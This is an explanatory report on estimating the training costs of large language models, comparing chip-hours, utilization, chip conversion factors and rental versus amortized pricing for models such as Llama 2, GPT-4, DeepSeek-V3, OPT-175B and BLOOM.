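| Model | A100-hours | Implied utilization (MFU) | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $4.10 |
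|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 184,320 | 41% | $276,000 | $756,000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 368,640 | 38% | $553,000 | $1.51 million |
| Llama 2 34B | 1,038,336 | 35% | $1.56 million | $4.26 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,720,320 | 43% | $2.58 million | $7.05 million |
| All four | 3,311,616 | 40% | $4.97 million | $13.6 million |

The family's average is 40%, the same as the usual assumption. Assuming 40% would have given the right total, with errors of up to 13% for individual models.

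The 34B model has the lowest utilization, possibly because of its hardware. Meta used two clusters. Its Research Super Cluster had a specialised network and a power limit of 400 watts per chip. The second cluster, which Meta normally used for its products, had a cheaper network and a limit of 350 watts. The 34B model is the only one the paper lists at 350 watts, so it probably trained on the second cluster. A lower power limit can slow a chip during heavy calculation. The cheaper network may have mattered less, since Meta found that it scaled almost as well as the expensive one up to about 2,000 chips.

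Another caveat is that the total of 3.3 million A100-hours includes the 34B model, which Meta held back because it hadn't had time to test the model thoroughly for safety. That model accounts for 31% of the hours, and the three models Meta released took 2.27 million.

The hours cover only pretraining, the initial training on text. Meta also produced chat versions of the models, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of replies. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues describe this as several months of work that required significant computing and annotation, but they don't give the hours. They also don't estimate how long the chips were in use for the whole project, so readers can't calculate the gap between development and final runs as they can for the original LLaMA.

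Meta owned both clusters, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that renting the chips for the 70B model would have cost $3,931,897. Epoch AI staff made the survey's estimates, using the rental price for a three-year commitment and adjusting for inflation. If they used Meta's published hours, the figure works out to $2.29 per A100-hour, about 50% more than Patel's $1.50.

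A year later, the estimate for the 70B model had changed to $3 million, according to Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, which reproduces figures from the survey's 2025 edition. Meta's hours were the same, so apart from rounding, the change probably comes from the price, which would now be about $1.74 per A100-hour. The same organization can therefore revise its estimate by roughly a quarter even when the developer has published an exact number of hours.

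### What SemiAnalysis reported about GPT-4

Stanford HAI surveyed 138 large models and found enough information to estimate the training cost of only 48. GPT-4 is one of the 48, although OpenAI has never published how many A100-hours it took to train.

The best-known figures come from SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, write that they gathered their information "from many sources", and they name none. The news site Wall Street News published a summary and translation the next day, under the title *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023). According to the translation, the run had these features:

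- about 25,000 A100s, running for 90 to 100 days
- a utilization of about 32% to 36%
- training compute of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- a cost of about $63 million, if OpenAI paid about $1 per A100-hour

The chips and days give 54 million to 60 million A100-hours:

25,000 × 90 × 24 = 54 million
25,000 × 100 × 24 = 60 million

Estimating from the computation and utilization gives almost the same answer. At 36% utilization, 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 53 million A100-hours, and at 32% it takes 60 million.

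The $63 million cost fits less well, because at exactly $1 an hour it would pay for 63 million A100-hours, or 105 days on 25,000 chips. For 54 million to 60 million hours to cost that much, the price would have to be $1.05 to $1.17 an hour. "About $1" could include those prices, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what OpenAI paid.

The reported design of GPT-4 also gives an estimate of its training compute. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus 55 billion parameters that every token uses. Each token passes through two experts, so about 277 billion parameters are active, which the article rounds to 280 billion. With 13 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP using 277 billion, or 2.18 × 10²⁵ using 280 billion.

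The parts of the model add up to 1.83 trillion parameters, which supports the figure of 1.8 trillion in the full translation of the Wall Street News article rather than the 18 trillion in the summary. The larger number is almost certainly a translation error. The discrepancy doesn't affect the cost estimate, because 6ND uses only the active parameters.

### How far to trust the figures

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Utilization can be calculated from the number of chips, the length of the run and the training compute, and the training compute may itself have been calculated from the parameters and tokens. If Patel and Wong calculated some of their figures this way, the figures would agree even if a source had been wrong about the number of chips.

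Details that don't appear in the cost calculation provide a better test. According to the article, OpenAI split the model's layers into 15 groups and divided each layer among eight chips, so one copy of the model occupied 120 chips. About 208 copies would fit on 25,000 chips. Each batch of training text had 60 million tokens in sequences of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 35 sequences per copy.

If each copy processes one sequence at a time, the formula from Narayanan and colleagues gives an idle time of (15 − 1)/35, or 40% of the working time, so the chips would be idle for about 29% of each step. If they otherwise ran as efficiently as they did for LLaMA-65B, utilization would fall from 48% to 34%, in the middle of the reported range.

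The match is partly luck. OpenAI could have used a schedule with less idle time, and hardware failures would have reduced the average further. Patel and Wong attribute the low utilization to failures and slow communication as well as idle time, and they don't understand how OpenAI avoided large idle gaps with so many groups of layers. The calculation suggests that a utilization in the low or mid-30s (%) is reasonable for a run of this design, but it can't confirm the design, which comes from the same anonymous sources.

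Patel and Wong write that they "heard" about the 15 groups of layers, and they present the poor connections between parts of the cluster as a guess. The article gives the number of chips and the length of the run, which determine the A100-hours, without such a warning, but it cites no document or named person for them. If the number of chips was 20,000, the same 90 to 100 days would give only 43 million to 48 million A100-hours.

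Wall Street News considers the article more credible because Patel had earlier published a leaked Google document that the head of Google DeepMind later confirmed was genuine. This is a reason to think Patel has real sources inside AI companies. But the article's numbers were pieced together from several people's accounts, which makes them harder to verify than a document, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

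Later researchers have continued to use the same duration. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), published by Epoch AI, gives 90 to 100 days for GPT-4. Unless Epoch AI has a separate source for the number, repeating it in a respected database makes it look better established than it is.

### GPT-4's rental cost

The assumed price of $1 is a third below the baseline from Patel's own survey six months earlier, though OpenAI may have received a discount through its partnership with Microsoft. The table shows the cost at this and other A100 prices.

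| Price per A100-hour | 54 million hours | 60 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00, assumed by Patel and Wong | $54 million | $60 million |
| $1.36, Azure's three-year price in January 2023 | $73 million | $82 million |
| $1.50, Patel's survey | $81 million | $90 million |
| $4.10, AWS's list price | $221 million | $246 million |

Stanford HAI puts GPT-4's rental cost at $78,352,034. This is 24% above SemiAnalysis' $63 million, and a higher hourly price explains the difference. At Azure's three-year price, the kind that Epoch AI's rule selects for OpenAI, $78.35 million pays for 57.6 million A100-hours, or 96 days on 25,000 chips. Stanford HAI therefore probably used SemiAnalysis' hours or very similar ones, in which case its estimate isn't independent evidence about the run. The estimate's eight digits come from multiplying rounded inputs, so they don't make it more precise.

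Comparing the survey's cost estimates for different models can also mislead. The estimate for GPT-4 is 20 times that for Llama 2 70B, but GPT-4 took 31 to 35 times as many A100-hours. The cost ratio is smaller because the survey's figures imply a price of $1.31 to $1.45 per A100-hour for GPT-4 and $2.29 for Llama 2.

The only figure from OpenAI itself comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, someone at an MIT event in April 2023 asked him whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He answered that it had cost more and didn't elaborate. Fortune (2024) says he "vaguely pegged" the cost, and Stanford HAI quotes the remark in the chapter that gives its own, lower estimate.

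Altman's answer could be consistent with 54 million to 60 million A100-hours in several ways. If he meant the final run alone, OpenAI would have had to pay at least $1.67 to $1.85 per A100-hour, which is within the range that large customers paid at the time. If he was including experiments and failed runs, $1 per A100-hour would be enough if the whole project used at least 100 million A100-hours. That would be 1.7 to 1.9 times the hours in the final run, a much smaller multiple than LLaMA's. He may also have been counting salaries, data or the people who rated the model's answers, which Patel and Wong leave out of the $63 million.

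*Report on Frontier Model Training* gives a much higher estimate for GPT-4, half a billion dollars in total, based partly on leaks indicating that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on computing and data in 2022. Some of that money probably went to other models and to running the company's products. The lowest estimate is Cottier and colleagues' amortized cost of $40 million for the final run.

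## Converting between A100-hours and hours on other chips

The hours for LLaMA, Llama 2 and GPT-4 are all A100-hours, so an estimator can compare them directly, but leading models since 2024 have mostly been trained on newer chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists hours on three of these chips in a single column: 2.788 million on H800s for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 million on H100s for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million on H200s for Apertus. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. All three have the same peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, so their hours are roughly comparable.

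Comparing H800-hours directly with A100-hours is misleading. The four Llama 2 models together took 3.31 million A100-hours, 19% more than DeepSeek-V3's H800-hours, but DeepSeek-V3 took more than twice as much computation to train. 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for the Llama 2 models.

Adding the hours together causes the same problem. A project that uses a million A100-hours and a million H100-hours has the same total as one that uses 2 million H100-hours, but at equal utilization the second project gets about 50% more computation. The estimator first has to convert everything to one chip:

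A100-equivalent hours = hours on the other chip × conversion factor

### Peak throughput, training speed and price

The easiest conversion factor to find is the ratio of the chips' peak throughputs. NVIDIA gives the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s, 3.2 times the A100's 312 trillion. This ratio doesn't depend on the date, software or seller, so it works well for comparing the capacity of whole clusters. It converts the hours of a training run correctly only if both chips reach the same utilization.

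The ratio of measured training speeds shows how long a run would have taken on A100s. The ideal test would train the same model with the same software on both chips. Without one, the closest match is between two Meta models of similar size, each trained on 2,048 chips. For LLaMA-65B on A100s, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates a utilization of 49.46%, or 154 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The 6ND formula gives a slightly lower 48%, apparently because it leaves out attention. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report 53.7%, or 531 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The H100 was therefore about 3.4 times as fast.

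Software can change this ratio a great deal. Patel and Nishball also report tests of a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s, in which 16-bit utilization rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December with no change to the chips. Narayanan and colleagues got 105 trillion useful FLOP/s per A100 in 2021. The H100s were 3.2 times as fast as that in January and 5.1 times as fast in December. But A100 software had improved too. Korthikanti and colleagues reached 169 trillion per A100 in 2022 with a larger model, and the H100s' December speed was only 3.2 times that.

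Multiplying hours on another chip by the ratio of its rental price to the A100's gives the number of A100-hours the same money would have bought, not the number needed to do the same work. *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists Azure's pay-as-you-go prices in March 2025 as $32.77 an hour for a machine with eight A100s and $98.32 for one with eight H100s, a ratio of 3.0. Other sellers and dates give different ratios. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly prices of $1.79 for an 80-gigabyte A100 and $3.25 for an H100, a ratio of 1.8.

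| Basis of conversion | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 3.2 |
| Peak, 8-bit on the H100 only | 312 | 1,979 | 6.3 |
| Speed, 65–70 billion parameters, 2,048 chips, 16-bit | 154 | 531 | 3.4 |
| The same, 8-bit on the H100 only | 154 | 703 | 4.6 |
| Speed, GPT-3 size, A100 in 2021 and H100 in January 2024 | 105 | 336 | 3.2 |
| Speed, GPT-3 size, A100 in 2021 and H100 in December 2024 | 105 | 534 | 5.1 |
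| Azure pay-as-you-go price, March 2025 | $4.10 | $12.29 | 3.0 |
| AWS Capacity Block, mid-2026, 80 GB A100 | $2.21 | $5.19 | 2.3 |
| Luo and colleagues' reference prices | $1.79 | $3.25 | 1.8 |

Training is cheaper on H100s than on A100s when the speed ratio is higher than the price ratio. With a speed ratio of 3.4, the H100 would have cut the cost by about 13% at Azure's prices and by almost half at Luo and colleagues' prices. Which chip is cheaper also depends on the job. Wu and colleagues ran database queries rather than training, and a single A100 machine handled 1.72 times as many queries per second per dollar as an H100 machine. Since the H100 machine's price was three times as high, it was only about 1.7 times as fast.

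### 8-bit training and lower utilization

Unlike the A100, the H100 can also calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which doubles its peak to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Measured by peak throughput, each H100-hour of 8-bit training would count as 6.3 A100-hours.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the chip's peak speed but raises its actual speed by less. In Patel and Nishball's December 2024 figures for the GPT-3-sized model, 8-bit training reached 39.5% of the 8-bit peak, or 782 trillion FLOP/s, which was 46% faster than 16-bit training. Some calculations still have to use 16 bits because they are sensitive to rounding errors, and faster arithmetic leaves the chip waiting for data more of the time.

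Luo and colleagues did 72% of their model's operations in 8 bits, on Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming chips. In a test with 1.7 billion parameters, this made training 1.36 times as fast. They calculate utilization against a mixed peak that allows for the share of operations at each precision:

mixed peak = 1 ÷ (8-bit share ÷ 8-bit peak + 16-bit share ÷ 16-bit peak)

For an H100 doing 72% of its operations in 8 bits, this gives about 1,546 trillion FLOP/s, or 5.0 times the A100's peak. A reported utilization can be used only with the peak the developer calculated it from. Applying the 39.5% to the H100's 16-bit peak would double the estimated hours.

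Lower utilization has the opposite effect on the conversion factor:

speed ratio = peak ratio × (utilization on the new chip ÷ utilization on the A100)

If an H100 runs at 25% of its peak throughput and an A100 would have run at 35% of its own, an H100-hour equals only about 2.3 A100-hours. Newer chips are prone to lower utilization because other parts of the hardware have improved less than arithmetic speed. Luo and colleagues list memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second for the A100 and 4.8 for the H200, a 2.4-fold increase, compared with a 3.2-fold increase in peak throughput.

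### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from July 2024 is a useful test because Meta published both the computation and the chip-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training budget as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces Meta's model card, which lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, 7.0 million for the 70B and 1.46 million for the 8B, or 39.3 million in total.

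Notebookcheck gives the 39.3 million hours as the total for the 405B model alone, which is 27% above the correct figure of 30.84 million. It also reports more than 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Those chips would provide only 21.2 million hours in 54 days, so the 54 days probably cover part of the run. At 16,384 chips, the full 30.84 million hours would take 78 days.

At 40% utilization on A100s, the same computation would take:

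3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 85 million A100-hours

Dividing the estimated A100-hours by the 30.84 million H100-hours gives a conversion factor of about 2.7. This is lower than the peak ratio of 3.2 because the H100-hours imply a utilization of 34.6%, while the A100 estimate assumes 40%.

Part of this difference comes from how people count operations. Patel and Nishball give Meta's own figure as 41% for the main part of the training and 38% for the long-sequence stage. NVIDIA's count for the model is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the six-operation rule, because it includes attention. Including that 9% raises the implied utilization to 37.7%, much closer to Meta's figures. Downtime and later training stages could account for the rest. If the 40% for A100s also includes attention, the estimate rises to 92 million A100-hours and the factor to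 3.0.

The assumed A100 utilization makes a larger difference. The run would take 70 million A100-hours at LLaMA-65B's 48% utilization and 98 million at the 34.6% implied for the H100s. So 85 million is a reasonable central figure, but it could easily be 15% too high or too low.

Multiplying A100-equivalent hours by an A100 price gives the cost of doing the same training on A100s, not the rent for Meta's actual run. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours, which would cost $62 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. The equivalent 85 million A100-hours would cost $127 million at $1.50 an hour and would have taken about seven months on 16,384 chips.

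### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains probably the best-known cost estimate for any AI model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the training run's H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per H800-hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer sequences | 119,000 | $238,000 |
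| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the $5.576 million isn't a bill it paid. The company reports 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, which gives exactly 2,664,000 hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. As with LLaMA, the total may therefore have been calculated from the chips' speed instead of recorded over the whole run. This probably matters little, because DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

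DeepSeek's reported hours are believable. Using 6ND, they imply that the H800s ran at 34.6% of their 16-bit peak, the same percentage as for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek trained partly in 8 bits, which has a higher peak, but mixture-of-experts models spend more time exchanging data between chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to check the figures and predicts about 2.5 million hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total. It predicts a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes a price of about $1.16 an hour.

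DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries. The post-training drew on a reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 hours are probably far too few to include that model's training. For comparison, *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 258,000 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning stage of another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1.

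DeepSeek's report states this exclusion directly after the total, but many readers mistook the total for the cost of developing a competitive model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of R1's release, describes the $5.6 million as one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. That implies a cost of about $280 million for a comparable model, more than GPT-4's final run would cost even at AWS's list price. The $280 million probably includes spending that DeepSeek's total leaves out, or refers to a more expensive model.

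*LLMs4All* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which is 9 to 18 times as much. This comparison is fairer because most estimates in that range also cover only the final run. SemiAnalysis' estimate of $63 million for GPT-4 gives a ratio of about 11. GPT-4 needed 6.5 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, and each dollar spent on DeepSeek-V3 bought about 1.7 times as much computation. Most of the saving therefore came from using less computation rather than from unusually cheap chips.

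*Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025) also correctly notes that DeepSeek-V3 used fewer GPU-hours than Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s and Llama on H100s, which are similar enough to compare hours directly. Llama took 11 times as many hours and about 12 times as much computation. It uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion.

The main objection to the popular reading is that a final run is only part of the cost. Patel and Nishball compared $29.1 million for Llama 3 405B with about $5 million for a DeepSeek model, but stressed that such figures cover a single successful run and exclude experiments and salaries. If DeepSeek's experiments followed the pattern Cottier and colleagues assume, all the computation for the model would have cost about $7 million to $22 million at the same $2 an hour.

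Some readers made the opposite mistake and doubted that DeepSeek had given a dollar figure. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, includes an example in which an AI fact-checker rejects the claim that the model took "2,788M" H800-hours. The fact-checker is right that this is a thousand times too many, but it also calls the $5.6 million cost an outside estimate, when the figure is in DeepSeek's own report.

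At 40% utilization, DeepSeek-V3's main training would have taken about 7.3 million A100-hours and cost $11 million at $1.50 an hour. That cost is about twice DeepSeek's figure for the same stage, so the low figure depended partly on newer chips.

### Two ways to price a mixed list of models

When a comparison includes models trained on different chips, each chip needs its own price. Luo and colleagues do this in their comparison of small language models, and they explain how they handle missing information:

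1. If the developer reported a cost in money, they use it.
2. If the developer reported chip-hours, or the number of chips and the length of the run, they multiply the hours by the price for that chip.
3. If there are only parameter and token counts, they use 6ND with the developer's chip and utilization where known. Otherwise they assume H100s at 70% utilization.
4. If there isn't enough information for any of these, they leave the model out.

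Luo and colleagues use hourly prices of $4.00 for the H200, $3.25 for the H100, $1.79 for the 80-gigabyte A100 and $1.29 for the 40-gigabyte version. They also use $1.79 for the A800, a version of the A100 for China, because providers rarely publish a price for it. They state this substitution openly, and it is reasonable because the two chips have the same peak throughput. For YuLan-Mini, which was trained on A800s, the method gives 27,073 hours and $48,461.

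The method's weak point is its assumption of 70% utilization. That is well above the best 16-bit results in Patel and Nishball's H100 benchmarks, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it usually gives a lower bound on hours. The assumption also makes models whose developers disclose little look cheap compared with models whose hours are reported. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, took 221,184 H100-hours, or $719,000 at Luo and colleagues' price. If Hugging Face had reported only the number of training tokens, 11 trillion, the same method would have given about 79,000 hours and $258,000. The reported hours imply a utilization of about 25%.

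Luo and colleagues priced their own model, Puro-2B, from the cost of their hardware and electricity, because Nvidia's license terms restrict renting out the RTX 5090. Spread over five years, that cost came to $0.31 per hour, or $6,891 for the 22,514 hours they used. The other models in the comparison are mostly priced at market rents, which include a provider's profit. Doubling Puro-2B's rate to allow for this would raise its cost to about $14,000, still less than for any of the other models.

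Kuiper and Bagheri use the same hourly price for nearly every model in their table, whether it was trained on A100s, H100s, H800s, H200s or GH200s (an H100-class chip combined with a CPU). That price is $5.191, the rate for an H100 in an AWS Capacity Block. Only their own run has a separate price, $3.36 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000. They do distinguish between the chips when estimating carbon emissions, using 400 watts for the A100, 600 for the RTX PRO 6000 and 700 for the others.

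Using a single price most distorts the cost of Fast-dLLM v2, the table's only A100 model. Its 768 A100-hours cost $3,987 at the H100 price but about $1,700 at AWS's Capacity Block price for an 80-gigabyte A100. The H100 price would have been defensible if Kuiper and Bagheri had first converted the A100-hours to H100-hours. At the peak ratio of 3.2, 768 A100-hours are about 242 H100-hours, which cost $1,260.

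The error doesn't change their main conclusion. Their own run cost about $11, so Fast-dLLM v2 is still more than 100 times as expensive after either correction. But a dollar cost quoted on its own depends heavily on the assumed hourly price. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million hours cost $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour, $9.1 million at Luo and colleagues' H100 price and $14.5 million at Kuiper and Bagheri's.

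## How rental estimates compare with what developers spent

Meta trained Llama 2 and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on their own clusters, so neither paid rent for the chip-hours it reported. For developers that own their hardware, Cottier and colleagues recommend adding the cost of electricity to the amortized hardware cost (the value the hardware loses during the run).

### The amortized cost of one A100-hour

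The calculation starts with the earliest purchase price available, which for the 40-gigabyte A100 is $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server, because Nvidia's eight-chip server cost 1.66 times as much as eight separate A100s. They then multiply by 1.23 for the network between servers, which they assume makes up 19% of the cost of a cluster:

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,627

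Cottier and colleagues assume that the hardware then loses value as fast as GPU price-performance improves, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. After one year, the hardware is worth 72% of what it cost. Its value when training starts is:

start value = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

For GPUs, they count the years from 90 days after release, to allow for delivery. The run's share of the cost is the value lost while it lasts:

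hardware cost ≈ start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.322. The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the loss on long runs. Over a full year it gives 32% instead of the correct 28%. One hour on a brand-new A100 costs:

$30,627 × (1 ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 ≈ $1.13

To estimate the cost of energy, they assume that Nvidia hardware draws 75% of the server's maximum power on average, add 10% to 25% for cooling and other losses in the data centre, and multiply by the average industrial electricity price. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the A100 section of the Jean Zay supercomputer drew 200 kilowatts while BLOOM was training. That is about half a kilowatt-hour per A100-hour, or 5 cents at an illustrative $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.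 Adding this brings the total for a new chip to $1.18 per A100-hour.

The A100 had been available for about 1.6 years when BLOOM's training began in March 2022. The formula gives $0.68 per A100-hour for the hardware, or $0.73 with energy. At that rate, the 1,161,261 A100-hours that Cottier and colleagues use in their estimate for BLOOM would cost $0.84 million. Their paper gives $0.8 million in one sentence and $0.9 million in another.

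### Why the rental estimates are higher

Rental-price estimates average about twice the amortized cost, partly because rent has to cover the building, staff and profit. Another reason, according to Cottier and colleagues, is that leading developers usually own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company.

For the A100, the gap also depends on the date. The table shows the formula's results at three dates for which AWS or Azure published a three-year price, with 5 cents for energy.

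| Date | Value of one A100 with its share of server and network | Amortized cost per A100-hour, with energy | Three-year rental price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $28,500 | $1.10 | $1.45 (AWS) | 1.3 |
| January 2023 | $14,100 | $0.57 | $1.36 (Azure) | 2.4 |
| July 2026 | $4,500 | $0.22 | $1.17 (AWS) | 5.4 |

The formula cuts the hardware's value by 28% a year, but A100 rents fell much more slowly. By 2026 it values the hardware at less than half of what AWS would charge to rent it for one year at the three-year price. The formula was designed for training runs up to the end of 2023, and it clearly undervalues old A100s in a shortage.

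The estimated hardware cost of $0.59 per A100-hour may already have been too low in 2022. Cottier and colleagues list a sale price of $12,500 for an A100 that year, only 17% less than in 2020. Their formula values a two-year-old chip at about $7,900, even if the developer had just bought it. Starting from $12,500 instead would raise the hardware cost to $0.94 per A100-hour.

The amortized cost is also too low for a developer that owns its chips because it omits interest and idle time. At an illustrative 8% a year, interest on the $30,627 tied up in the hardware adds 28 cents an hour, a quarter of the hourly hardware cost. The formula counts only the hours a run used, but chips also lose value between runs. If a new cluster is idle for a quarter of the year, the lost value comes to $1.50 per hour of use instead of $1.13.

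Cottier and colleagues found that assuming chips lose value at 0.18 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.14 raised their cost estimates by only 10% on average. At the faster rate, chips lose a larger share of their value during the training run, but they are also worth less when it starts, which partly offsets the increase.

### OPT-175B

Developers rarely publish both what a run cost and how much computing it used. Cottier and colleagues could test their estimates on only two models, OPT-175B and BLOOM.

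OPT-175B trained for 793.5 hours, which comes to $1.98 million at the $2,500 an hour in Meta's logbook. The rental estimate is $1.5 million, or 24% lower, and the amortized estimate is $0.7 million, or 65% lower.

The $1.98 million estimate multiplies $2,500 an hour by 793.5 hours, and neither number comes from a bill. The price is a rounded figure from a warning to engineers, which *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a course text, quotes: "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." The 793.5 hours are a calculation that assumes top speed and no interruptions.

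The run took much longer than that. *OPT 175B*, a page of technical notes, dates it from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days, although one of the lead developers has said it took 56 days. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team had 1,024 GPUs for three months in all. If the logbook is right that idle servers cost $2,500 an hour, Meta was also paying during the interruptions.

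| Time counted | Hours | Cost at $2,500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted training at top speed | 793.5 | $1.98 million |
| 56 days | 1,344 | $3.36 million |
| 63 days | 1,512 | $3.78 million |
| Three months | about 2,190 | about $5.5 million |

The rental estimate is 55% to 60% lower than the cost over 56 or 63 days, and the amortized estimate is about 80% lower. In this comparison, most of the rental estimate's error comes from the number of hours rather than the hourly price. At the same hourly rate, the longer periods would have given an estimate of $2.5 million to $2.9 million.

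OPT-175B is also an odd test of the amortized method, because Meta seems to have rented the chips. *OPT 175B* notes that the logbook is full of terms specific to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If Meta did rent them, the $2,500 included Microsoft's profit, and an estimate of the cost of owning the chips should be lower.

### BLOOM

BLOOM's developers trained it on a public supercomputer, so there was no commercial bill. Cottier and colleagues start from the €3 million cost of the whole project, given in a grant description. The final run used 37.24% of the project's energy, and the same share of the cost is about €1.1 million, or $1.2 million. Their rental estimate of $1.99 million is 66% higher than this figure, and their amortized estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million is 25% to 33% lower.

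Energy is a rough way to divide the grant. *BLOOM* reports that some of the earlier experiments ran on V100s, and these older chips use more electricity for the same computation. Dividing by hours gives a different answer. *Short history*, by BigScience, the research collaboration that built BLOOM, describes an application for 5 million compute hours. If the €3 million paid for all 5 million, the final run's 1.08 million hours would be worth only about €650,000. But the project may have received a different number of hours than it applied for, and an A100 hour should count for more than a V100 hour.

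The model's Hugging Face page gives another figure for the project, equivalent to $2 million to $5 million of cloud computing. Dividing the two estimates for the final run by 37.24% gives project totals of $2.1 million to $2.4 million by the amortized method and $5.3 million by the rental method. The published range is almost as wide as the gap between the methods, so it can't show which is better.

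Sources also differ on BLOOM's A100-hours. Cottier and colleagues use 1,161,261, while *BLOOM* reports 1,082,990. The larger number is probably the planned budget with two digits swapped, since Le Scao and colleagues had calculated 1,161,216 before training began. Using the reported hours would lower the rental estimate from $1.99 million to $1.85 million.

GENCI, the French agency that owns Jean Zay, also gives 1,082,990 hours, but it may be repeating the developers' figure. Luccioni and colleagues' paper offers a better check. It reports a training time of 118 days, 5 hours and 41 minutes, which on 384 chips comes to 1,089,670 hours, within 1% of the reported total. The reported hours therefore probably exclude the four spare servers, although the rounded 3.5 months in *BLOOM* suggested the opposite. BigScience's announcement mentions both 384 and 416 A100s, and counting all 416, including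 the spares, would raise the total to about 1.18 million hours.

| Model | Cost implied by reported figures | Rental estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM | $1.2 million | $1.99 million | $0.8–0.9 million |

The rental estimate was closer for OPT-175B, which Meta apparently trained on a commercial cloud, and the amortized estimate was closer for BLOOM, which was trained on a public machine whose operator doesn't have to make a profit. The errors are also within the 90% interval that Cottier and colleagues give for their amortized estimates, which is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs.

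Two models are too few to measure the average error of either method, especially since they are almost the same size and were trained on the same chip within a few months of each other. The comparison also tests mainly the price, because the developers of both models published enough to calculate the hours. The error could be larger for a model like GPT-4, whose hours are estimated from anonymous sources.

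### Experiments and failed runs

Both methods usually cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues use a multiplier of 1.2 to 4 to include the rest of development, but they base it on little evidence, and that evidence measures several different things.

| Evidence | Total as a multiple of the final run |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 and its smaller versions, without other experiments | 1.14 |
| Meta's AI computing as a whole | 1.5 |
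| OPT-175B, by its developers' estimate | about 2 |
| BLOOM, by energy | 2.7 |

The GPT-3 figure is a minimum because it leaves out failed attempts and tests. Meta's figure, which compares experiments with training, is probably too low as well because it counts further tuning and retraining as training.

The OPT figure comes from a footnote to an estimate of carbon emissions, in which Zhang and colleagues estimate that the total cost was about twice as high "with ablations, baselines and downtime". Ablations are tests that change or remove one part of a model at a time, and baselines are smaller models for comparison. If the emissions estimate assumed uninterrupted training, downtime alone would account for a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, leaving little of the doubling for experiments. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describes early tuning experiments that became useless when the team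 found a bug in the code that splits a layer's calculations among chips.

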